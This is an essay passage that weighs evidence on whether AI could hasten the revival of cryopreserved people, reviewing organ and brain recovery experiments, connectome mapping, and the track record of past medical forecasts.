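Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive who remains a part-time adviser there, responded in August 2026 to Amodei's remarks about curing most diseases. Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* reports that she believes AI could eventually cure all diseases. But she thinks people pay too much attention to regulation and too little to the lack of the right biological data, which she considers the larger obstacle in many areas. She is optimistic about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, tissue images and patient outcomes. Much of this does not exist for complex chronic diseases, and without it, she argues, even a very capable AI would have an incomplete picture of human biology.

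Simo has a financial interest in this argument, since she co-founded ChronicleBio, a company that collects such data. But McCarty makes a similar case about cells. Most methods record only a small fraction of a cell's molecules, and only at a single moment, so they miss how the molecules change. An AI trained only on such snapshots might find patterns without learning what causes what.

The usual reply is that an AI like Amodei's "virtual biologist" could help produce the missing data. Measurement can improve quickly. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. McCarty describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI needs better laboratory tools to reach its potential and biologists will need AI to build some of those tools. The data shortage is therefore a source of delay, probably a serious one at first, but it need not be permanent.

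However, more measurement doesn't always bring understanding. McCarty observes that biologists can now read DNA far better than they can understand it. They can sequence millions of organisms and still not know which genes to change to make a cell do what they want.

The data shortage is especially severe for revival. Cancer researchers can learn from millions of patients whose outcomes they know, but nobody has revived a preserved person. The most useful data would probably be recordings of a living brain's activity together with a detailed scan of the same brain after preservation, from which AI could learn how structure relates to behavior. Researchers could collect such pairs from animals, and later from volunteers, and better instruments would make this much easier. It is too late to make these recordings for people already in storage, so an AI would have to apply general rules learned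 from other brains, and it could do so only for details that their preserved tissue still shows.

### Results that would show the limits giving way

A much higher success rate in phase 2 would be good evidence that AI had begun to model disease accurately. If 24 of the next 40 AI-discovered drugs passed, compared with the usual 12 to 16, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But drug development could still be slow even if AI chose better drugs. If a new drug went from the choice of a target to approval in two or three years, outside an emergency and with normal standards of evidence, that would show that development had become faster. A regulator's decision to accept a simulation in place of a long animal study would also show this.

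The most informative result for revival would be an AI-led program solving a hard problem in whole animals after far fewer rounds of experiments than specialists expected. Reversible cryopreservation of a mouse would be a good test, because only about half of the biostasis practitioners gave it even odds by 2050. If an AI-led team achieved it by 2030 after two or three rounds of experiments, a lag of 10 or 15 years would be much more plausible.

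## What damage to brains and organs can be reversed so far

Researchers have reversed some damage to brains and organs, but they have not yet revived any mammal from storage at very low temperature. They can restart many of the cells in a pig's brain hours after the animal died, though not the brain's coordinated activity. They can also store a rat's kidney for months and then transplant it, but human-sized organs are much harder to cool and warm evenly.

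### Restarting the brain after the heart stops

Consciousness and measurable electrical activity in the brain disappear within 30 seconds of an abrupt cardiac arrest, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, and brain cells run out of fuel within minutes. The usual estimate is that a warm brain tolerates five to eight minutes without blood flow.

People have recovered from much longer cardiac arrests when they were very cold. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a doctor skiing in Norway, fell into a stream and was trapped under the ice for 80 minutes. Her temperature dropped to 13.7°C and her heart stopped, yet she recovered and returned to medicine. In 2019 Alessandro Forti and colleagues described a 31-year-old man in Italy who made a full neurological recovery after nearly nine hours in cardiac arrest. Chest compressions and then a heart-lung machine kept some blood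 moving for most of that time, so his case doesn't show that a brain can survive nine hours without blood.

Surgeons have tried to produce this protection deliberately. In a trial led by Samuel Tisherman at the University of Maryland, doctors treat people whose hearts have stopped because of massive bleeding, usually from gunshot or stab wounds. They flush the aorta with ice-cold salt water to cool the brain to roughly 10–15°C, repair the wound, and rewarm the patient with a heart-lung machine. Tisherman announced in 2019 that the team had done this with at least one patient, but did not say whether anyone had survived. The team planned to compare about ten cooled patients with ten others, enough to detect only a very large benefit.

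The evidence from animals is much better. In 2003 Wilhelm Behringer and colleagues reported that dogs cooled to about 10°C could survive 60 to 120 minutes without circulation and without brain damage. Song and Dever describe earlier experiments in which Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf replaced dogs' blood with a clear solution and cooled the animals to slightly above freezing. The dogs' hearts and brain activity stopped completely, but they later ran around the laboratory. These animals received no cryoprotectant and were not cooled to anywhere near the temperatures used for storage.

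### Pig brains hours after death

In all of these cases, cold protected the brain early. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019), Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues at Yale tested how much could be recovered when treatment started hours after death. They took the brains of pigs killed for food and, four hours after death, connected them to a machine called BrainEx. For six hours it pumped a blood substitute containing oxygen and protective drugs through each brain at body temperature. The team compared these brains with others that received a simpler fluid or none.

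The treated brains began to use oxygen and glucose again. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. Neurons in slices cut from the hippocampus could still fire. The untreated brains were disintegrating by the same point, ten hours after death.

However, none of the treated brains showed any coordinated electrical activity. Drugs in the fluid that quiet neurons may partly explain this, and the team washed them out before testing the slices. Six hours was too short to show whether cells would die later, which can happen days or weeks after a brain loses its blood supply. The pigs were only six to eight months old, and young brains tolerate a lack of oxygen better than adult ones.

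The preserved cells also had some damage. Under an electron microscope, Vrselja and colleagues found holes and broken membranes in every group, including brains they had flushed only one hour after death. This fits the synaptic damage that Darwin found in cats after 30 minutes. A neuron can therefore still be able to fire when some of the fine structure around it is already damaged.

Researchers in Guangzhou later restored coordinated activity, but only after shorter delays. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) added a working pig liver to the circuit that supplied the brain. They then recorded alpha and beta waves, which normally accompany waking activity, during six hours on the machine.

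| Time without blood flow | Alpha or beta waves with a liver in the circuit |
|---|---|
| about 14 minutes | lasted six hours in all five brains |
| 30 minutes | returned in all five brains and lasted to the end in four |
| 50 minutes | lasted to the end in all five brains |
| 60 minutes | returned in all brains but faded after three to four hours |
| 240 minutes | never appeared |

Without a liver, the waves disappeared within three to five hours in four of five brains, even though those brains had gone only about ten minutes without blood. The liver seems to have helped partly by making ketone bodies, which the brain can use as fuel when glucose is low.

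The Yale team's BrainEx experiment also began after a 240-minute delay. The 240-minute result therefore suggests that the drugs used to suppress neural activity were not the only reason the Yale brains showed no brain-wide electrical activity, although the two teams used different fluids.

Restoring brain waves is also much easier than getting an animal to recover. An isolated brain can produce normal-looking rhythms for six hours, but those rhythms don't show whether it could still recognize food. In another part of the study, Guo and colleagues cut off the brain's blood supply for 30 minutes in living pigs. The pigs had areas of dead tissue in their frontal lobes, and two of the seven in each group died within a day.

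These limits may move. Vrselja and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments the longest survivable interruption in blood flow at body temperature ranged from 4 minutes to an hour. Such a wide range suggests that much of the harm depends on how blood flow returns, which doctors can change. The machines do not appear to be the obstacle. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, used one to control the brain's circulation separately from the rest of the body in anesthetized pigs. It kept the brain functioning for about five hours, though those brains had never gone without blood.

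### Whole pigs and donated human brains

The Yale team then adapted its method to the whole body. *Cellular recovery after prolonged warm ischaemia of the whole body* (2022) describes OrganEx, a machine the team connected to pigs one hour after cardiac arrest, without cooling them during that hour. It circulated an equal mixture of the pig's own blood and a protective fluid. The treatment reduced cell death and restored some cell functions in several vital organs.

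In an interview for Scientific American's *How Scientists Revived Dead Pigs' Organs*, two of the researchers say the fluid mattered because blood is a living tissue whose own cells are dying after an hour, and pumping blood alone worked terribly. They say the pigs' hearts visibly contracted, but the team did not properly assess the heartbeat. The brains showed no coordinated activity, but the experiment could not have shown whether it would return, because the researchers had cooled and anesthetized the pigs and given them drugs to block neurons.

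Irzyk (2026) reports in *This Week In Science* that Bexorg, a company from the same university, now keeps donated human brains on a similar machine for 24 hours to test drugs. The brains show very little coordinated firing, and the company keeps them under anesthetic to reduce it further.

These experiments support the idea that a brain's cells survive for hours after legal death. They are also useful for biostasis, because restoring circulation after a delay could let a team deliver preservatives to more of the brain. But restarting cells does not reverse vitrification or fixation, and nobody has tried these machines on a brain that had been vitrified or fixed.

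### Storing an organ and restarting it

Reversible preservation works best in very small animals. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that they had trained nematode worms, which are about a millimeter long, to respond to a smell, and that the worms still remembered it after being vitrified and rewarmed. This is the only experiment described here in which a whole animal kept a learned memory through vitrification.

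The best result in mammals is with rat kidneys, reported in *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers filled kidneys with cryoprotectant and tiny particles of iron oxide, cooled them to −150°C, and stored them for up to 100 days. To rewarm a kidney, they placed it in a coil that produced a rapidly alternating magnetic field. The field heated the particles, which warmed the kidney from blood vessels throughout the organ at once. The researchers then washed out the chemicals and particles and transplanted the kidneys into five rats whose own kidneys they had removed.

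All five rats survived the 30-day study. Their new kidneys worked poorly at first. Creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove from the blood, peaked after two or three days and took two to three weeks to fall to the level in rats with fresh transplants. Eden and Dutkowski (2023), in *Prolonging Preservation or Assessment of Organ Quality*, call the result a milestone and say no one had preserved a solid organ outside the body for longer. The donors and recipients came from the same inbred strain, so the experiment did not test whether storage makes rejection more likely.

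In 2009, Gregory Fahy and colleagues reported that one rabbit had lived on a vitrified kidney, but nobody had reliably repeated such a success. The Minnesota team's earlier attempts had avoided ice and cracks, but the kidneys did badly because the cryoprotectant poisoned them. The team succeeded after it switched to a less toxic mixture and improved the timing with a model of how chemicals spread through tissue.

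Damage to a kidney is easier to reverse than damage to a brain. A damaged kidney that works poorly in the first weeks can often return to normal by replacing lost cells in the lining of its existing tubes, because one new lining cell works much like another. If a brain replaced its lost connections with new ones, it might be healthy but would have lost whatever the old ones stored.

In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues reported that they had vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus at −196°C and rewarmed them. Neurons in the rewarmed slices fired and signalled to one another, and their connections could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. The team also vitrified whole mouse brains and recovered activity in slices cut from them afterwards.

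This is a stronger result than recovering living cells because it shows that part of the machinery for making memories can work after vitrification, though it does not show that old memories survived. A slice has no connection to the rest of the brain and is thin enough for oxygen and chemicals to soak in, whereas a whole brain would have to restart its own circulation before the neurons starved.

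### Why a whole body is harder

Size is the simplest part of the problem. When an organ is cooled from outside, the time its center takes to cool grows roughly with the square of its thickness. A rat's kidney is about 1 centimeter thick and a human brain is about 14 centimeters wide, so the brain's center takes roughly 200 times as long to cool.

Han and colleagues cooled the kidneys at about 20°C per minute, ten times as fast as their cryoprotectant required. The center of a human brain would cool 200 times more slowly, at 0.1°C per minute, which is 20 times too slow for the same mixture. More concentrated mixtures can vitrify at such slow rates, but they are generally more toxic, so preventing ice in a large organ tends to poison it.

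Warming leaves less room for error than cooling. The rat kidneys had to warm at about 50°C per minute to avoid forming ice, and the coil achieved 72°C per minute. The glassy tissue can also crack if one part warms faster than another. Sharma, Rao and colleagues say in *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys* (2021) that heating from the surface fails for samples as small as about 3 milliliters, less than a teaspoon.

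Heating with nanoparticles should avoid most of this, because the magnetic field passes through a large organ almost as easily as a small one. In 2024 the same Minnesota group, in work led by Lakshya Gangwar, vitrified a pig liver of about one liter and separately rewarmed two liters of cryoprotectant at around 88°C per minute. The team did not transplant the liver or show that it could function, but the results suggest that heat transfer is no longer the main barrier to storing a human-sized organ.

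Enough particles also have to reach the organ. Each rat kidney received about 22 milligrams of iron, based on the flow rate and concentration that Han and colleagues give. A human kidney weighs more than 100 times as much, so at the same ratio it would need 2 or 3 grams, and a whole adult would need more than a kilogram. *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* reports a method that purified 0.72 grams of particles in two and a half hours, which is adequate for a kidney but far below what a whole body would need.

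The variety of tissues in a body is a harder problem. Han and colleagues could choose a cryoprotectant mixture and a schedule that suited kidneys, leaving the mixture in long enough to reach every cell but not long enough to poison them. In a whole body, the time needed to reach every cell in one organ may be long enough to poison another.

Even in the rat kidney experiment, ice formed in the fat attached to the kidneys, apparently because little blood flowed there and too little cryoprotectant got in. The nanoparticles also spread unevenly, because some parts of the kidney have denser blood vessels than others. Surgeons can trim the fat off a kidney before transplanting it, but they can't remove every tissue with a poor blood supply from an animal and still revive it.

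Revival by repair might not need the whole body. Many cryonics patients have had only their heads stored, on the assumption that future doctors could provide a new body. Storing only the head removes some of these conflicts but leaves the brain, which is the hardest organ to get chemicals into and the least replaceable.

### Preserving structure without function

Preserving structure is much easier when the tissue doesn't have to work again. Song combined fixation with vitrification at the research company 21st Century Medicine. The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's small-mammal prize in 2016 for a rabbit brain and its large-mammal prize in 2018 for a pig brain. To check each brain, the researchers removed the cryoprotectant from thin pieces and examined them under an electron microscope. According to Song and Dever, the images showed no damage from ice or shrinkage.

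The prize-winning work showed that the connections in a large brain can survive storage in a traceable form. Nobody traced every connection in either brain, and the procedure began while the animals were alive under anesthetic, so it did not include the delay that follows a human death. In 2026, Nectome reported preserving the fine structure of a pig's whole brain with a procedure that began within minutes of the heart stopping and was intended for people who choose a medically assisted death. The result supports preservation under tightly planned conditions but provides little evidence about people who die unexpectedly.

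Researchers had much less evidence about the older method, vitrification without fixative, until early 2026, when Fahy and colleagues published *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. The study included samples from a human brain stored for more than a decade. The cells were severely shrunken, but most looked intact, as did their synapses, and the team saw no sign of ice damage. When the team removed some of the cryoprotectant, neurons in the human samples returned to their normal shapes.

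This evidence addresses the complaint that cryonics organizations had never shown what their methods preserve. It also makes it more plausible that, as Merkle believes, shrinkage mostly squeezes connections without breaking them, at least in a well-treated brain. But small samples from one person can't show that the wiring survived everywhere, and many patients received less cryoprotectant or none.

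In the same study, washing out part of the cryoprotectant restored the visible anatomy of rabbit brains, but washing out more of it damaged the cells. Fahy and colleagues think a better procedure could prevent this. Until someone develops one, rewarming a patient and removing the cryoprotectant would probably cause further damage.

### Mapping a brain

Emulating a brain requires a map of it, and these maps have grown quickly. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

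The mouse project is especially relevant to revival because it measured both activity and structure in the same piece of brain. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the living mouse watched videos, then sliced and scanned the tissue. They found that neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect to each other. Rules like this could help researchers infer what a neuron did from its wiring alone.

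The table compares the largest maps with the size of a human brain.

| Brain | Approximate neurons | Human brain is larger by | Portion mapped at synapse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | 280 million times | all, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | 620,000 times | all, in 2024 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 times | about 1/500, in 2025 |
| Human | 86 billion | n/a | about one millionth, in 2024 |

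It took 38 years to go from mapping a worm's neurons to mapping a fly's, which are about 460 times as numerous. The multiple from fly to human is more than a thousand times larger than the one from worm to fly. Scanning the mouse sample produced about 1.6 petabytes of images. A human brain has more than a million times the sample's volume, so scanning one at the same resolution would produce roughly 2 million petabytes.

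Checking the map may take more work than storing it. Software traced most of the fly's neurons, but people still spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. If the work grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need about 20 million person-years. No project could hire that many people, so a human connectome depends on AI that makes very few mistakes or corrects its own.

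### Making a map run

Simulating a brain requires rules for how its neurons behave as well as a map of their connections. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of the fly's brain from its connectome. They treated every neuron as the same basic unit and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

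Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system differently. They fixed the connections according to the wiring map, then used machine learning to find the neurons' unknown properties by training the model to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Nobody had trained it on those measurements, so this is good evidence that knowing a circuit's wiring and purpose can reveal a lot about its activity.

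These successes weaken the argument that a wiring diagram is useless without recordings. They do not show that researchers can recover an individual's memories, because the feeding and motion circuits are nearly the same in every fly. Working out what a particular patch of human cortex had learned is also much harder than working out that a visual circuit detects motion.

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The body walked, groomed and fed, and the company promoted the result as a brain upload. The brain map does not include the nerve cord that controls a fly's legs, so other software had to produce the leg movements. The model also used general rules for its neurons and did not reproduce anything the original fly had learned. It is better described as a simulation of a typical fly, built from one fly's wiring, than as that fly's survival.

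No one has yet read a memory from preserved tissue. Aspirational Neuroscience has offered $100,000 to the first team that decodes a memory from a static map of a brain's connections. In a convincing experiment, researchers would train some animals and not others, preserve them all, and give the scans to colleagues who did not know which animals had been trained. Working out what a particular animal had learned would be much stronger evidence than telling the two groups apart, since training might leave a general mark on the brain that reveals nothing about the memory itself.

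### The milestones that remain

Repair and emulation lead through different milestones. The table gives a likely order for each, starting from the results already achieved.

| Step | Repair of the original brain | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An organ of human size works after vitrification and transplant | Researchers decode a learned memory from an animal's preserved brain |
| 2 | A whole mammal's brain regains coordinated activity after vitrification | An emulated worm or fly shows what that individual had learned |
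| 3 | A mouse recovers from vitrification with its memories | Researchers map an entire mouse brain |
| 4 | A larger mammal does the same | An emulated mouse behaves like the original and keeps its memories |
| 5 | A person recovers after storage with a new, reversible method | Researchers scan a whole human brain in enough detail |
| 6 | Doctors repair and revive someone preserved with an older method | An emulated person has the memories and personality of someone preserved |

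Some of these steps could overlap or come in a different order. For example, a company might scan a human brain before anyone had emulated a mouse if scanning became cheap. The important gap in the repair column is between steps 5 and 6, because the first five steps depend on avoiding damage and the sixth requires reversing it. Most biostasis practitioners thought the chance of achieving the fifth step would not reach 50% until after 2050. Emulation has no such gap between steps 5 and 6 if the older methods kept the necessary information.

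So far AI has helped mostly with emulation. It traces neurons through millions of images and has also recovered some information that isn't obvious in them. In 2024 Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained software to identify, from electron microscope images alone, which chemical messenger a fly's neuron releases. It was right for 94% of neurons, though people can't reliably see the differences in the images. This result is modest, but it directly counters the objection that such images record no molecular information.

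The software could learn this because researchers already knew the correct answer for many neurons. To train AI to read memories the same way, they would need detailed brain scans of many animals with known memories, and each scan is still a major project.

AI has contributed much less to repair. The pig and kidney results came mainly from better fluids, pumps, surgery and heating, and the calculations behind the kidney protocol used a conventional model of how chemicals move through tissue. AI could plausibly help find less toxic cryoprotectants, because researchers can test many mixtures quickly on cells and small pieces of tissue. That would speed up the first two steps in particular, since toxicity was the remaining problem with the rat kidney after researchers had solved ice and cracking.

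## How past forecasts about medicine turned out

Nobody has reached the later milestones on the way to revival, so any date for them is a guess. Earlier experts made similar guesses about organ transplants, limb regrowth, aging and suspended animation, and many of their dates have now passed. Famous failures are a poor guide to these experts' accuracy, because people tend to remember only the forecasts that were badly wrong. Whole sets of forecasts that were written down in advance and can be scored give a fairer picture.

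### RAND's experts in 1964

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the military, asked experts what would happen over the next 50 years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the procedure, called Delphi, which was meant to collect expert opinion without letting the most senior or persuasive person sway the rest. The experts never met as a group. They answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and between rounds they learned what the others had said.

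Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. They divided the participants into six panels, one of which covered scientific breakthroughs. In the first questionnaire, they asked this panel for inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second, they listed 49 of these and asked how likely each was to happen in each of several periods. From the answers, they worked out the year by which each expert gave an event a 50% chance of happening, then took the median of those years. In the last two questionnaires, they asked people who disagreed with the majority for their reasons and passed some of these on to the whole panel.

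The experts' opinions converged but did not necessarily become more accurate. The median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, perhaps partly because Gordon and Helmer reworded the question.

The table compares the main medical forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer show most of the median dates only on a chart, but they list the events in order and state some dates exactly, so the other dates can be narrowed to a range.

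| Forecast | Median date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap contraception | 1970 | Achieved (the pill was already on sale) |
| New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–1975 | Achieved first for kidneys, later for hearts and livers |
| Implanted artificial organs of plastic and electronics | 1975–1983 | Partly achieved |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not achieved |
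| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | Achieved in 2000 |
| Chemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | 2000–2020 | Not achieved |
| Drugs that raise intelligence | 2000–2020 | Not achieved |
| Chemical control of aging, adding 50 years of life | 2020–2100 | Not achieved, but the date may not have passed |

Some of these forecasts were very good. In 2000 a team in Paris reported that it had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in infants by giving them a working copy of a gene, although the treatment later caused leukemia in several children. Gordon and Helmer also predicted that organ transplants would be common by 1984. That year American surgeons transplanted about 7,000 kidneys, but only a few hundred hearts and a few hundred livers. Pacemakers were common by then too, though there is still no permanent artificial kidney, liver or lung. RAND's own review,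 *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), counts artificial organs and oral contraception among the successes and notes that aging is still not under control.

The successful forecasts mostly involved replacing or correcting one well-understood part, while the failed ones required control over something much less understood, such as the immune system, limb growth or the brain. There are too few forecasts to prove a rule, but reviving a preserved person clearly belongs in the second group.

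The forecast of general immunization was the most clearly wrong, and many other people made the same mistake. In 1966, Time's *The Futurists* reported that nearly all experts expected bacterial and viral diseases to be virtually wiped out by 2000. In 2000, more than a million people died of AIDS alone, a disease doctors had not yet identified in 1966.

The experts also gave dates by which they were 90% confident of each advance, typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-odds dates. The median forecast put immunization 30 years away, so by this rule they would have been 90% confident of it within 54 years, or by 2018. The forecast failed even after allowing for the experts' own uncertainty.

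Two panels in Gordon and Helmer's study forecast when a "long-duration coma" would let people travel into the future, which is close to what cryonics offers. The science panel's median was 2600 or later, and one objection was that organisms are too delicate. The space panel's median fell between 2000 and 2100, at least 500 years earlier. This gap supports Gordon and Helmer's warning that precise dates that far ahead mean little.

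### Kahn and Wiener's lists for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded. They listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century, and 25 they considered less likely but important.

Kahn and Wiener put human hibernation on their "very likely" list twice, once for hours or days and once for months to years. They put suspended animation for years or centuries on their "less likely" list, along with the artificial growth of limbs and organs and "true" artificial intelligence. They called the items on this second list even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, converts to a probability between about 17% and 83%.

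They were much more confident about the first list. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks this most likely means they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. He also considers a milder reading, that they gave most of the innovations perhaps a 65–90% chance.

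The forecasts were overconfident on either reading. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and technical backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", with "Not Yet" in the middle. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. Both hibernation forecasts were among the four rated worst, along with forecasts of nuclear explosives being used for mining and of a cheap defense against ballistic missiles.

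The futurist Andy Hines thought 45% was surprisingly low, so he scored the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Hines had earlier put the accuracy of his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%. Those were different forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but people who grade their own predictions are tempted to be generous.

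About half of the forecasts were correct overall, but accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including health, biotechnology and computing. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other group. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more powerful, so forecasters could estimate when a given use would become practical. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that electronics was the exception, and that the Hudson Institute expected far too much in other fields, including drug development.

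This matters for revival because a forecast such as Amodei's combines both kinds of prediction. Forecasters can estimate when powerful AI will arrive partly from trends in computing. There is no comparable trend in how much brain damage doctors can reverse, so a forecast could easily be good on when AI will arrive but bad on when revival will become possible.

Kahn and Wiener's record was not unusually bad. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined earlier American predictions and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more accurate than people who predicted change, so a poor record for bold forecasts is not by itself evidence for cautious ones.

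Cryonics supporters have made the same mistakes. In 1988 Mike Darwin and Steve Harris wrote a two-part article for the magazine *Cryonics* predicting the state of medicine in 2008. Darwin reprinted Kahn and Wiener's "less likely" list and invited readers to laugh at it. He also argued that it is harder to predict what medicine will achieve in 20 years than what it can ultimately achieve, and the mistakes in his own forecasts support this.

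Darwin and Harris were right that surgeons would do more operations through small incisions, and that cholesterol-lowering drugs would spread but heart disease would remain a major killer. But they expected effective treatments for most autoimmune diseases by the late 1990s, far fewer people paralyzed by spinal injuries, and drugs in the early 21st century that would partly rejuvenate the brain. They also predicted powerful new antibiotics and antiviral drugs designed from the structure of microbes' enzymes. Such antiviral drugs arrived and transformed the treatment of HIV and hepatitis C, but the antibiotics mostly did not arrive. Darwin later admitted this and blamed high costs and poor profits more than any scientific obstacle.

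### A panel that did better

The best-looking record comes from a smaller exercise in 2001, when researchers at RAND asked experts how likely various advances were to be in widespread clinical use within 20 years. About 17 years later, Shekelle and Goldman asked new panels, which included some of the original experts, to judge the results for *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (2018). The panels rated 10 of 17 forecasts about Alzheimer's and heart disease "close to correct", 5 "directionally correct" and 2 "not correct". They gave the Alzheimer's forecasts a B+ overall and the heart forecasts a B.

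The ratings look less impressive next to the probabilities. The table shows some of the forecasts.

| Advance in widespread use by 2021 | Chance given in 2001 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance scans replace coronary catheterization | 100% | Not correct |
| Mechanical pumps for failing hearts | 50% | Close to correct |
| Pacemakers or defibrillators to control atrial fibrillation | 50% | Not correct |
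| Prevention that cuts cardiovascular disease by 90% | 40% | Close to correct |
| Amyloid-based treatment that prevents or delays Alzheimer's | 40% | Close to correct |
| Catheter treatment to control atrial fibrillation | 20% | Directionally correct |
| Animal organs for transplant | 1–3% | Directionally correct |

Cardiovascular disease did not fall by 90%, and no drug to prevent Alzheimer's came into use. The forecasts about both counted as "close to correct" because the experts had thought success less likely than failure and research was still under way. At least 7 of the 10 forecasts with this rating were about advances that had not come into widespread use. The experts deserve credit for not expecting these advances, but they had not successfully predicted new treatments.

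Shekelle and Goldman's standard for "directionally correct" was even looser. A forecast could earn this rating if the advance arrived but mattered less than expected, or if it ran into unexpected difficulties but remained an active area of research. If someone in 2026 gave revival a 90% chance by 2040, and by then nobody had been revived but several laboratories were still trying, judges could call the forecast directionally correct, though anyone who had planned around the date would probably disagree.

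The Alzheimer's forecasts can be tested more fairly using their probabilities. The experts gave two of the five advances a 30% chance and the other three a 40% chance, so they should have expected 1.8 successes on average. None of the five was in widespread use when the judges met. If the advances were independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.7² × 0.6³, or about 11%. The experts may have been too optimistic, but the result could easily be bad luck, especially because all five advances depended on progress against the same poorly understood disease.

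These experts were also more cautious than many of their colleagues. Shekelle and Goldman cite a 2001 article that described Alzheimer's treatments as close, and a prominent researcher who in 2000 expected doctors to soon have several drugs that could slow or even halt the disease. Asking people for a probability and a deadline seems to make them more cautious than asking what is promising. Another possible explanation is that journalists quote researchers who are more optimistic than average.

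Experts can also fail to foresee progress that is already close. The panels missed three important advances: scans that show the proteins involved in Alzheimer's, pacemakers that make both sides of a failing heart beat together, and a way to replace a heart valve through a blood vessel, without open-heart surgery. Doctors first replaced a patient's aortic valve this way in 2002, only a year after the panel met, and American regulators approved a device for it in 2011.

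The 2001 exercise included a third panel, on cancer and the biology of aging. Its forecasts would be the most relevant to revival, but Shekelle and Goldman lacked the resources to score them.

### Deadlines for cancer

The public often hears a campaign's deadline as a forecast, though it is not quite one, because supporters may choose an ambitious date to raise money. In December 1969, campaigners ran newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and proposed doing so by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later. In the 1980s, the National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000. The rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, fell by only about 4%.

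In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a new goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. He meant that doctors would prevent cancer, catch it early or keep it under control as a chronic illness, not that nobody would get it. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

Research did make cancer much less deadly, as the campaigners had predicted, but it took decades longer than they expected. By 2022 the American death rate from cancer was 34% below its 1991 peak, a decline that averted about 4.5 million deaths over that period. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, turned one form of leukemia from a disease that usually killed patients within several years into one that most can live with, which is what von Eschenbach wanted for all cancers.

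The cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022, or about 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would fall by about 74% in a century, and a 95% cut would take more than 220 years. Amodei's forecast of a 95% cut in 5 to 10 years would require progress roughly 22 to 45 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would not be enough unless the average year of research also became more productive than it has been. Part of the fall since 1991 came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research cannot speed up.

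### Promises made for the genome

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA, began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 2005. Its leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years early, although small gaps remained until 2022.

The promised medical benefits took longer. When President Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said the work would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. In 2001 the project's leader, Francis Collins, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 doctors would have genetic tests for the risk of up to a dozen common conditions. They expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

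Companies were selling such tests by 2010, but they were not very useful. That year, researchers who had followed more than 19,000 women for about 12 years reported that a score based on 101 genetic variants did not predict heart disease any better when added to ordinary risk factors. Common diseases turned out to depend on a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect. Collins himself wrote in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest.

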